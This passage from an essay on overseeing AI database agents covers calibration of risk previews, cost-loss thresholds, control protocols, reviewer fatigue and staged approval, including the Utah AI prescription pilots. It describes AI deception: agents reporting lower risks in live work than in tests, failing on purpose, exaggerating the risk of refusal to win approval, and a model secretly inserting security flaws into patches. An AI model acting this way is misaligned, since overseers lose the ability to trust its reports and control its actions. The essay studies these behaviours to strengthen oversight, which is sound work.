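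These correlations are all weak, and they concern behaviour such as giving in to pressure, not the results of database plans. Still, they give little reason to think that an agent has special insight into what it will do. The shop should give the separate predictor the full plan and the agent's record, and preferably use a different model for it, since the second agents in Kaddour's study shared a model with the first and were overconfident too.

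Keeping scores out of training has a bigger drawback, because training on outcomes is one of the few methods that have made agents' forecasts better calibrated. A compromise is to train only on sandbox runs of fixed commands, chosen without regard to the forecasts. If the agent has to learn the task at the same time, the reward for success should be large enough that the agent never gains by failing deliberately. After training, the shop has to test the agent again. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before.

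Unannounced checks work best when they resemble ordinary work. The shop can slip copies of past requests into the agent's queue and compare its forecasts with those from announced tests. It can also ask for two previews of the same plan in separate sessions, describing one as a test and the other as a live job. This takes little effort because nobody has to run the plan. If the agent consistently states lower risks in the live previews than in the test previews, by more than the usual variation between repeated previews, the shop has evidence of selective honesty. Matching previews are weaker evidence of honesty, since the agent may have recognised both as tests.

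## How much skill to require

Even if the shop has measured the agent's previews and found no sign of false reporting, the overseer still doesn't know whether they are good enough to act on. That depends on what she would do without them and how serious a mistake would be.

### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have used the cost-loss model to study this kind of decision since the early twentieth century. A decision maker either pays a cost *C* for a precaution or risks a loss *L*. For the overseer, the precaution is a full review, in which an engineer checks every command and rehearses the plan on a copy of the database. A review costs $500 and, in the model, always prevents the outage, which would cost $10,000.

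If the probability of an outage is *p*, skipping the review costs *pL* on average, while the review costs *C* whatever happens. The overseer should therefore review the plan when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio, here 500/10,000, or 0.05. She should review the plan to split the orders table, which has a stated risk of 0.06, and let a plan rated 0.04 run. Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value* that this rule gives the lowest average expense if the probabilities are calibrated, and that each user needs a different threshold. He lists estimates of real cost-loss ratios, such as 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

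### Relative value

Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, used this model to measure how much weather forecasts help. His score is

relative value = (base-rate expense − forecast expense) / (base-rate expense − perfect expense).

The base-rate expense is what the overseer would pay on average if she knew only the base rate. She would then review every plan or none, whichever was cheaper. The perfect expense is what she would pay on average if she reviewed only the plans that would otherwise cause an outage. A score of 1 means the forecasts are as useful as perfect foresight, 0 means they are no more useful than the base rate, and a negative score means they are less useful than the base rate.

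If a stated risk of 0.05 or more counts as a warning, the agent warned of 24 of the 40 outages and raised 96 false alarms. Reviewing those 120 plans costs $60,000 and the 16 missed outages cost $160,000, an average of $110 per plan over all 2,000 plans. The table repeats the calculation for a business that loses $1,000,000 in an outage.

| Average expense per plan | Outage costs $10,000 | Outage costs $1,000,000 |
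|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $200 | $20,000 |
| Review every plan | $500 | $500 |
| Review on warning | $110 | $8,030 |
| Perfect foresight | $10 | $10 |
| Relative value of the warnings | 0.47 | −15.4 |

The same forecasts are useful in the first case but harmful in the second, where following the warnings costs 16 times as much as reviewing everything. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) advise users to go back to the base rate when the forecasts' value is negative.

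The score can also be written with the hit rate *H*, the false-alarm rate *F*, the base rate *ō* and the cost-loss ratio *r*:

relative value = [min(*r*, *ō*) − *Fr*(1 − *ō*) + *Hō*(1 − *r*) − *ō*] / [min(*r*, *ō*) − *ōr*].

If an outage cost $1,000,000 and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the hit rate would have to exceed about 97.7% for relying on the warnings to cost less than reviewing every plan. The agent would have to catch all 40 outages in the test, since 39 is only 97.5%. Even then, the warnings would save $466 a plan, so one missed outage would cancel the savings from more than 2,000 plans.

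Warnings are worth following only if the plans with warnings are risky enough to review and the rest are safe enough to skip. Outages followed 20% of the agent's warnings and 0.85% of the plans without one. The warnings therefore help when the cost-loss ratio, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an outage, is between 0.0085 and 0.20. For a $500 review, that means an outage costing between $2,500 and about $59,000. The warnings' value peaks at 0.55, the Peirce score, when the ratio equals the base rate of outages, which here corresponds to a $25,000 outage.

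Even good weather forecasts are useful only for some ratios of the cost of a precaution to the loss it could prevent. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) evaluated AI forecasts of unusual warmth one day ahead. A single forecast had value only for ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and an ensemble had value for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. A $500 review to protect a $5 million database has a ratio of 0.0001, which is below both ranges.

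### Choosing the warning threshold

The warning threshold is part of the problem with the $1,000,000 outage. A threshold of 0.05 suits a $10,000 outage, but a $1,000,000 outage calls for 0.0005. The overseer would then review nearly every plan, skipping only those to which the agent gives less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an outage. If the agent is calibrated at such low probabilities, its previews can't make her worse off on average.

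A smaller change can also reverse the result. Suppose the agent warned more readily, catching 32 outages but raising 200 more false alarms. If an outage costs $10,000, the average expense would rise from $110 to $122. If it costs $100,000, the average would fall from $830 to $482, just below the $500 for reviewing everything. The stricter threshold has the better threat score and the looser one has the better Peirce score, but which is better for a particular shop depends on its costs.

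The shop should choose the threshold on one set of plans and measure its value on another, because picking the best threshold in hindsight overstates the value users can expect (Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues, 2023, *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*). The real value may also be lower than measured if conditions change or the sample is small, according to *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre.

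An overall skill score is a poor substitute for this calculation. The Brier skill score equals the average relative value over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1, and most of those ratios are irrelevant for rare harms. Richardson gives the example of five-day forecasts of heavy rain, an event with the same 2% base rate as the outages. The forecasts' Brier skill score was only 0.06, but their relative value reached about 0.6 for users with low cost-loss ratios.

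### Requirements for different harms

Overseers can also use the model to work out how good previews must be for a given harm. For calibration, the plans an overseer leaves unreviewed must cause the harm less often than *C*/*L*. The hit rate must be high enough that following the warnings does better than both reviewing every plan and reviewing none. The rule of three gives a sample size of about 3*L*/*C* plans without a warning, all of them harmless.

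The formulas don't include the prediction's horizon, which depends on whether the shop can undo the harm. If it can, the prediction only has to cover the time until somebody would notice and reverse the change. For permanent harm, it has to cover every delayed effect. Reversibility also affects the size of the loss, because an outage that ends with a quick rollback does less harm.

The next table is an illustration, not a standard. It assumes that a review costs $500 and that the false-alarm rate is 4.9%. The base rate is 2% in the first four rows. In the last row it is 0.15%, the upper limit estimated from 2,000 plans with no data loss.

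| Harm | Assumed loss | Harm rate among unreviewed plans | Hit rate | Horizon | Harmless plans in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and quick to undo, such as slow pages | $1,000 | below 50% | none is high enough for reviews to pay | one hour | 6 |
| Serious but quick to undo, such as a short outage | $10,000 | below 5% | above 13% | 24 hours | 60 |
| Serious and slow to undo, such as corrupted orders | $100,000 | below 0.5% | above 77% | next run of every scheduled job | 600 |
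| Severe and slow to undo, such as a long outage in peak season | $1,000,000 | below 0.05% | above 97.7% | next run of every scheduled job | 6,000 |
| Permanent, such as a lost database | $5,000,000 | below 0.01% | above 94% | as long as anyone needs the data | 30,000 |

The database agent's hit rate of 60% is enough only for the short outage. The required hit rate in the last row is lower than in the row above because the assumed base rate is lower, but it is much harder to check, because the shop would need dozens of lost databases to measure a hit rate of 94%.

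A cheaper precaution makes the calibration requirement stricter. If a $50 automated check prevented the same harm, the overseer should use it even when the stated risk is a tenth as high.

### One standard or one for each use

An organisation could avoid these calculations by setting one standard for every plan. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of this kind, in which the agent asks a person whenever its probability of success is below a fixed threshold, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. Such a rule is easy to audit, and nobody can adjust it to get a favoured plan approved.

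The best objection to a common standard is the contrast between 0.47 and −15.4. Requiring a 60% hit rate would approve the agent for a business that loses money by relying on it, while requiring 97.7% would rule it out for a shop that benefits. A supporter could reply that a common standard is still useful as a minimum. For example, an organisation could require every agent to beat the base rate before anyone works out what its previews are worth for a particular job.

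Setting a standard for each use fits the model better, and researchers have begun to apply it outside weather forecasting. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) scores epidemic forecasts by how much decision makers would spend if they followed them. Somebody has to estimate the loss, though, and an overseer who wants to skip reviews could choose a low figure. But she only has to judge whether an outage costs between $2,500 and $59,000, not the exact amount, and she can write down that judgement before seeing the test results.

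If the agent decides for itself when to ask for a review, the shop has to test that decision too. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for language models. A model should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. When an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%.

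Researchers tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would ask for help half the time. This threshold ranged from about 53% to over 100%, meaning that some models would ask more than half the time even when certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The models' implied estimates of their own accuracy were too high in 66% of the cases studied. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

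One model made almost perfect decisions after being trained to write out the cost calculation, even on a task it had not trained on. However, each question included the likely accuracy of the model's prediction. Without that information, the model made the right choice about 84% of the time. The overseer should therefore apply the threshold herself, using probabilities that the shop has tested for that type of plan.

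### A guaranteed cap on bad outcomes

Another approach sets a limit on how often bad outcomes may happen and adjusts the agent's freedom to stay within it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published such a method in May. The agent proposes several actions and scores their usefulness, *U*. One action is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Weaker AI models then score every action, and the system adds up how far each model's score for an action differs from its score for the fallback. This total, Δ, is the penalty for the action. The system chooses the action with the highest

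*U* − *λ*Δ,

where *λ* is the current level of caution. After each action, it updates the caution:

new *λ* = *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*).

Here *α* is the cap, *η* sets the size of the adjustment, and *ℓ* is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. With a cap of 5%, one bad outcome raises the caution as much as 19 good ones lower it.

Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* actions the share of bad outcomes is at most

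*α* + [(*λ̄* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1] / *n*,

where *λ*₀ is the starting caution and *λ̄* is a level at which the system always picks the fallback. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It does require that the fallback never causes harm, that the system observes every outcome, and that every other action gets a penalty above zero. Bounded delays in reporting outcomes loosen the limit only temporarily. Random errors in the reports also matter less over time, but a consistent bias would not fade.

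The main experiment used 300 software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough patch was the fallback. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch, each seeing only four random files from the project. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows how many repairs would have succeeded if the system had chosen at random between the thorough patch and the fallback, with the same share of flawed patches.

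| Cap | Flawed patches used | Repairs that succeeded | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback only | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| No cap | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The system stayed close to its caps, but at these settings it beat random choice by less than a percentage point. It seems to have worked mostly by limiting how often the agent used the thorough patch, and much less by recognising the flawed ones. The guarantee doesn't depend on skilful overseers, because the system grows more cautious until it has to use the fallback, whatever their scores. In a simpler version of the experiment, the system chose the fallback 66% of the time under a 5% cap.

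The method did better in a text adventure with moral choices. With a 15% cap, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about as much reward as without a cap. The method also adapted quickly. When the researchers raised the chance of a secret instruction from 20% to 80% partway through a series of repairs, the rate of flawed patches was 6.1% under a 5% cap, compared with 18.2% for a system based on majority votes.

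The most serious objection is that the system becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, which may be too late for rare disasters. If it starts with no caution, the mathematical limit always allows at least one bad outcome, however low the cap. To remove that allowance under a cap of 1 in 10,000, the shop would have to set the starting caution so high that the agent used only the fallback for the first 10,000 plans.

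Overman and Bayati accept that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend using it alongside monitoring of individual actions. The shop could also cap a milder event, such as a wrong deletion that the backup repairs. A safe fallback may be harder to find, since leaving the database alone is itself risky when the disk is about to fill up. The shop would still need the cost-loss model to choose the cap. A 2% cap on outages would change nothing here, because the agent already meets it without oversight.

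### Harm too great for any forecast

Some harms may be so severe that no attainable skill would justify relying on a preview. The model gives this view some support, because skipping a review saves at most $500 while the possible loss has no upper limit. A test of *n* harmless plans can justify skipping a $500 review only for losses up to about 500*n*/3 dollars. The limit is $333,000 for 2,000 plans and $5 million for 30,000. A loss of $1 billion would require 6 million plans, all tested under realistic conditions.

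It is also unclear whether anyone can produce trustworthy probabilities for such events. Smith (2006), in *Predictability past, predictability present*, argues that every weather model has errors that better data or settings cannot fix. He concludes that fully "accountable" probability forecasts, whose only defect is a limited number of simulations, may never be possible. An agent's picture of a database is also incomplete, and a disaster may start in the part it leaves out.

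Refusing to rely on forecasts doesn't remove the risk, however. A human reviewer can also miss a fatal command, and delaying a security update may expose the data to an attack. Smith himself thinks imperfect forecasts are useful. One of his examples is Charlotte, who runs power stations and fills her gas reserves when a cold spell is reasonably likely. The extra stock costs little if the forecast is wrong, while running short would be very expensive.

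But Charlotte uses the forecast to add a precaution, whereas an overseer who skips a review because the stated risk is low is removing one. If the forecast is wrong, the result could be a disaster that the review would have prevented. For catastrophic harms, overseers should add checks when the stated risk is high and keep the normal checks even when it is low. *Think Before You Act* (2026) similarly requires human confirmation for irreversible actions, even when they appear to comply with every policy.

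This restriction makes sense when the necessary test is larger than anyone could run, but it is too strict to apply to every irreversible plan. For a $5 million database, 30,000 realistic sandbox runs and tested limits on what the agent can delete might be enough to justify skipping a $500 review.

### What the model leaves out

The largest omission so far is that reviews can fail. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) handles this by dividing the cost of the precaution by only the part of the loss that it can prevent. If a review prevents half of all outages, the threshold for a $10,000 outage rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and the relative value of the warnings falls from 0.47 to 0.33. If it prevents fewer than a quarter, reviewing only the plans that draw a warning costs more than reviewing none. If it prevents half and an outage costs $1,000,000,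 reviewing every plan costs an average of $10,500 a plan instead of $500, because the other half of the outages still happen.

People miss errors in agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a programming agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, but the company suggests approval can become a habit.

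False alarms can make reviews less accurate as well as more expensive. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who checks 25 actions perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each additional one. When the software sent all 125 test actions to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the fatigue and used deliberately difficult actions, so the percentages don't describe real reviewers. The shop can measure its own reviewers as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends, by slipping known bad cases into their queue and counting how many they catch.

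The model also treats each plan separately, although one unnoticed error can spoil later work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a similar calculation. In its example, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, so the best policy would be to review nothing if errors did not spread. When errors spread through later unreviewed actions, the best policy is to review about a fifth of all actions.

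An overseer usually has more than two choices. Suppose moving a plan to the night costs $50 and cuts the loss from an outage from $10,000 to $2,000. The move is worthwhile when the risk of an outage exceeds about 0.006, and a full review becomes cheaper than the move only above 0.225. The plan to split the orders table has a risk of 0.06, so it should run at night without a full review.

Some losses have no obvious price. Palmer and Richardson allow the loss to include human suffering, but the calculation still needs a number for it. Richardson suggests asking people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If the overseer would rather pay for a review than accept a 3% chance of the outage, but would accept a 2% chance, her threshold is between 0.02 and 0.03. This method avoids putting a price on the harm and accounts for people's dislike of large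 losses. It doesn't help much with deaths or other harms that people refuse to trade against money, or with probabilities too small for anyone to judge.

The person who sets the threshold may not be the one who suffers the loss. Suppose an outage costs the shop $10,000 and costs the independent sellers on its website $90,000. The shop gains from following the agent's warnings if it counts only its own loss, but when the sellers' losses are included, the threshold falls to 0.005 and the relative value of the same warnings is −0.67. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a similar problem at the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Less than 0.01% of their agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review, and the harm from a threat that everyone misses may fall on the public.

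Including the sellers' losses corrects the threshold, but the sellers still haven't agreed to the risk. The shop could ask them what risk they would accept, or promise to compensate them for outages, which would make their losses part of its own.

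## Using tested previews to approve plans

Two plans can have the same well-calibrated risk of an outage and still need different responses from the overseer. Suppose the risk is 0.20 for each. In the first plan, it comes from a command that may contain a mistake, which a full review would probably find. In the second, it comes from a worn-out disk that could fail during any heavy job, so reviewing the commands wouldn't help. The overseer should review the first plan and postpone the second until someone has replaced the disk.

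### The same risk, different remedies

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this problem costs. They studied controllers, programs that watch an agent and decide whether to let it continue, hand the task to something more capable, or quit. Many controllers estimate the probability of failure and step in when it passes a threshold. But the value of stepping in is

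*τ* = *Q*(step in) − *Q*(continue),

where *Q* is the expected result of each option, including its costs. A failure probability describes only the second term.

An ordinary log lacks the first term for runs where nobody stepped in. The researchers therefore used prefix branching. They replayed an agent's recorded steps up to a decision (the prefix), checked that each step matched the original, and then tried every option from there. The agents were small Qwen and Llama models doing simulated household chores. A run scored 1 point for success, -1 for failure and 0 for quitting, with small deductions for handoffs and extra steps. A controller's regret is how many points it lost by not choosing the option that turned out best.

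| What the controller learned to predict | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.51 |
| Points from continuing | 0.45 |
| Whether a handoff will succeed | 0.12 |
| Points from a handoff | 0.09 |
| Points from continuing and from a handoff | 0.07 |

The first four controllers had the same inputs, learning method and type of decision rule, so the difference in their results came from what they learned to predict. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, the best option was a handoff 46% of the time and quitting 48% of the time, and the two kinds of case were mixed across the whole scale. Recalibration couldn't separate these cases. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agents' stated confidence from 0.46 to 0.006 but didn't change the regret of a controller using that confidence.

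In those tests, the handoff went to the simulation's built-in expert. For a more realistic test, the researchers used GPT-5.4 instead and ran the controllers live on 300 new tasks:

| Controller | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continues | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| Always hands off | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Trained on failure | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Trained on the results of each option | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% |

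The last controller succeeded more often and used fewer handoffs, though the test can't separate the effect of better handoffs from that of quitting at better times. Its average score was 0.02 points, barely above the −0.01 for quitting at the first decision.

The benefit also depends on what stepping in can achieve. In a simulated science laboratory, the same approach cut regret only from 0.25 to 0.17. On mathematics and factual questions, where stepping in meant asking the same model to check its answer, the reductions were 0.03 and 0.02, and the smaller one could be due to chance. When the expert took only two or three steps and the run then ended, predicting the handoff's value alone was no better than predicting failure, and only the controller that predicted both values still did better.

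### What a preview should add

A preview should therefore forecast the result of each option the overseer has, including refusing the plan, changing it and stopping it partway. For the plan to split the orders table, with the same costs as before ($10,000 for an outage by day, $2,000 at night, $500 for a review and $50 to move the job), it might look like this:

| Option | Outage risk | Expected cost |
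|---|---|---|
| Run at midday as written | 0.06 | $600 |
| Review, then run at midday | 0.02 | $700 |
| Run at night | 0.06 | $170 |
| Refuse, and keep one table for another month | 0.10 | $1,000 |
| Start at midday, then stop halfway | 0.50 | $5,000 |

Refusing is riskier than running the plan because the table is outgrowing the server. Stopping halfway is worse still, since it would leave some orders in the old table and some in the new one. An overseer who sees something odd at step six needs to know this before she stops the plan, so the preview should include the last step at which she can stop safely and instructions for undoing the work done so far.

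The shop can test these forecasts by restoring a snapshot in the sandbox and running each option from it. Zhang and colleagues found that running both continuations took about twice as long as running one, but the shop doesn't have to try every option for every plan. In a version with four options, the researchers kept 92% of the improvement by running only a quarter of the extra branches, chosen where the predictions were least certain.

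The forecast for each option needs its own calibration check, especially the forecast of what happens if overseers refuse the plan. An agent that gains from approval could accurately report the plan's risk as 0.06 but exaggerate the danger of doing nothing. Testing only the plans that ran would not reveal this exaggeration.

### How people use the forecasts

Good forecasts help only if the overseer uses them well. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that people tend to rely more on AI advice when a task is harder and less predictable, even if the AI is less accurate on such tasks, and that they check less carefully under time pressure or mental strain. The paper also presents a mathematical model in which people can over-rely on AI without being careless.

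In the model, a worker chooses how much work to give an AI and how hard to check the results. More checking catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. At any fixed level of checking, the worker's expected benefit changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so it is nearly always best to delegate everything or nothing.

With the paper's default numbers, this can change abruptly. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so doing the job by hand is worth 4.5 points minus the effort, and passing on the AI's work unchecked is worth 3.1. A worker who is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile does the job by hand if the effort subtracts 1.39 points, but passes on the AI's work unchecked if it subtracts 1.41. The success rate then drops by 10 percentage points. The employer gains 14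 points from a success and loses 12 from a failure, and its benefit falls from about 7.1 points to 4.9.

An overseer may face the same incentive, since she does the work of a review but bears only part of the loss from an outage. She could rationally skip a review the shop would want, even if she believed every number in the preview. Huang and colleagues show that a better AI can make this worse for some workers. The model describes a rational worker who knows how reliable the AI is, so it doesn't show how common the problem is among real overseers.

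Experiments such as *Looks Fine to Me*, which studied people who supervise programming agents, suggest that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has found the faults. The shop should therefore test the overseer and the previews together. It could have her review old plans whose outcomes are known, with the preview hidden for a random half. Suppose that without previews she stops 60% of the plans that would cause an outage. With previews, she stops 90% of the dangerous plans that carry a warning but only 20% of those that don't. If the agent warns of 60% of outages, she now stops 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% of them. The previews have barely helped, because she looks less carefully for dangers that the agent missed. Having her write down her own estimate before she sees the agent's might help, and the same test would show whether it does.

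False alarms are a separate problem. Four in five of the database agent's warnings are false, so there is an 11% chance that the next ten will all be false, even if the warnings are as accurate as before. An overseer who doesn't expect such a run may conclude that the warnings are worthless. Printing the record beside each warning would help, for example "10 of the last 50 warnings like this came true".

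### Loosening oversight in stages

An organisation can shift to relying on previews in stages. It can begin by reviewing every plan, then review a sample, and finally let plans run based on the preview alone.

Utah is trying a similar sequence in medicine. On October 5, 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. ABC News (2026), in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, describes three stages:

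| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Other accounts differ on the details. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* (KSL) describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients, which would make 600 in all.

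By the rule of three, if none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such events is below about 3%. With 600 patients, the limit falls to 0.5%. These limits may be acceptable for acne creams, since a wrong choice seldom does lasting damage, but they would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

We also learn less about the AI from the first stage than we might assume from the 3%. Physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient, so a clean record in this stage shows that the AI and the physicians are safe together. The evidence about the AI alone is how often the physicians agree with it, and they may agree too readily if they see its recommendation before making their own.

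A sample of 100 is also small for a 95% target. If the company calculates agreement on one prescription for each of the first 100 patients, an AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would fail about 21% of the time. Nolla reports more than 96% agreement in earlier real-world cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested over 10,000 cases beforehand. Those cases could support a much lower limit, but only if the patients in them resembled the pilot's and somebody checked what happened to them.

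The random sample in the third stage finds rare errors slowly. If 1 prescription in 200 is wrong, the AI would have to issue about 6,000 before a random tenth of them had a 95% chance of including an error. By then, about 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Reviewing every side effect and escalation should uncover many errors sooner.

An earlier Utah pilot set longer stages. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians are to review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after 1,250. In the first five months, the AI generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and the reviewers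 were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has started an independent review.

For outages that cost $10,000, the shop's stages might look like this:

| Stage | Before the plan runs | To move on |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | The overseer reviews every plan | Previews beat the base rate for that type of plan, and at least 60 plans without a warning prove harmless in realistic sandbox runs |
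| Review by sample | She reviews every plan with a warning and a random tenth of the rest | The outage rate among unreviewed plans is clearly below 5% |
| Preview alone | Software approves every plan without a warning, and she reviews the others | No further stage, but checks continue afterwards |

The sandbox runs in the first stage should use each plan as the agent wrote it, before the overseer corrects anything. Otherwise the shop, like Utah, would struggle to separate the AI's record from its reviewers'. The shop should set the agent's stage separately for each type of plan and each harm. The agent might reach the last stage for index rebuilds while staying in the first for anything that deletes records.

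### When to test again

A test result applies only to the model, tools and type of work tested. A new model may be underconfident where the old one was overconfident, so the shop should return to full review until it has tested the replacement. It should do the same when the agent gets a new tool, changed instructions or a new type of task. The shop may not know that it needs to retest if a supplier updates the model without telling it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, is a useful precedent. It requires written approval signed by all parties for any change to the agreed protocol, and it bars the company from using the exemption for any service outside that protocol.

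Retesting can take less work than the first test. The new model can write previews for the 2,000 stored plans, and the shop can score them immediately because it already knows the outcomes. The shop still needs some fresh plans, because the new model will propose different plans from the stored ones and may have seen the old results in training.

A change in the base rate can also make a good agent's previews less safe to rely on. Suppose heavy holiday traffic doubles the outage rate from 2% to 4%, while the agent's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. Outages among plans without a warning then rise from 0.85% to 1.7%. If an outage costs $40,000 and a review costs $500, the overseer should review any plan with a risk above 1.25%. During the holidays, that includes plans without a warning, which the overseer could previously approve on the preview alone.

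If the signs of danger are the same as before and only the base rate has changed, the shop can correct the stated risks without a new test:

new odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

A stated risk of 0.06 would become about 0.12. If the traffic causes new kinds of outage, this correction isn't enough and the shop has to test again.

### Watching calibration without false alarms

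Between tests, the shop will want to check whether the forecasts are still calibrated. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for this. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run each month on that month's new plans, has a 46% chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated agent at least once in a year.

One solution is to bet against the agent. The shop starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each outcome, it takes the agent's stated risk *p* and picks a rival estimate *q*. If an outage follows, the stake is multiplied by *q*/*p*, and if not, by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). When the agent's risk is right, the average multiplier is

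*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 1,

so the bet is fair. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the shop looks after every plan. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* uses the same principle and learns its rival estimates from earlier outcomes.

For example, suppose the agent states a 0.02 chance of an outage for every plan and the shop bets on 0.05. Each outage multiplies the stake by 2.5, and each harmless plan shrinks it by about 3%. After 200 plans with the 4 outages expected at 0.02, the stake falls to 0.09. With 10 outages it is about 26, and the shop has good evidence that the agent understates the risk.

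This method reacts slowly after a long run of good results. After 1,200 plans at the expected rate, the stake would be so small that if the true risk then rose to 0.05, the shop would need about 1,100 more plans to detect the change. The shop can instead divide the stake into twelve parts and start one each month. A part started when the risk rose would reach 20 after roughly 360 plans, and the chance of a false accusation from that year's stakes would still be at most 5%.

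The overseer's refusals and corrections would bias these bets, as they bias any operating log, so the shop should bet on a random sample of proposed plans that it runs unchanged in the sandbox. No betting scheme can check a stated risk of 1 in 10,000 within a useful time, so for permanent data loss the shop has to watch for near misses and for changes that the previews left out.

### What should withdraw approval

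Before the shop loosens oversight, while nobody is yet relying on the time saved, it should write down what would make it withdraw approval. Withdrawal can mean going back to full review for the affected type of plan. Reasonable triggers are a betting stake that reaches 20, a serious consequence that the preview didn't list, stated risks that are lower in live work than in tests of the same plans, and any unreported change to the model or tools. Missing outcome data should also be a trigger, since an agent will always seem to be doing well if nobody records its results.

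A single disaster is a harder case because it may be bad luck. If the agent runs 1,200 plans a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the database, there is an 11% chance of at least one such loss. One loss doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, but it is still a good reason to suspend approval. If the real risk were 1 in 1,000 and the database were worth $5 million, leaving a month's 100 plans unreviewed would carry an expected loss of $500,000, while reviewing them all costs $50,000.

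Someone also needs clear authority to act on a trigger. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, three months after it began, in a letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The state agencies in charge replied the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026), and the pilot was still in its first phase when its first results came out the following month. Whoever was right, the dispute shows why the shop should decide in advance who can withdraw approval, and choose someone whose targets don't depend on how many plans the agent completes.
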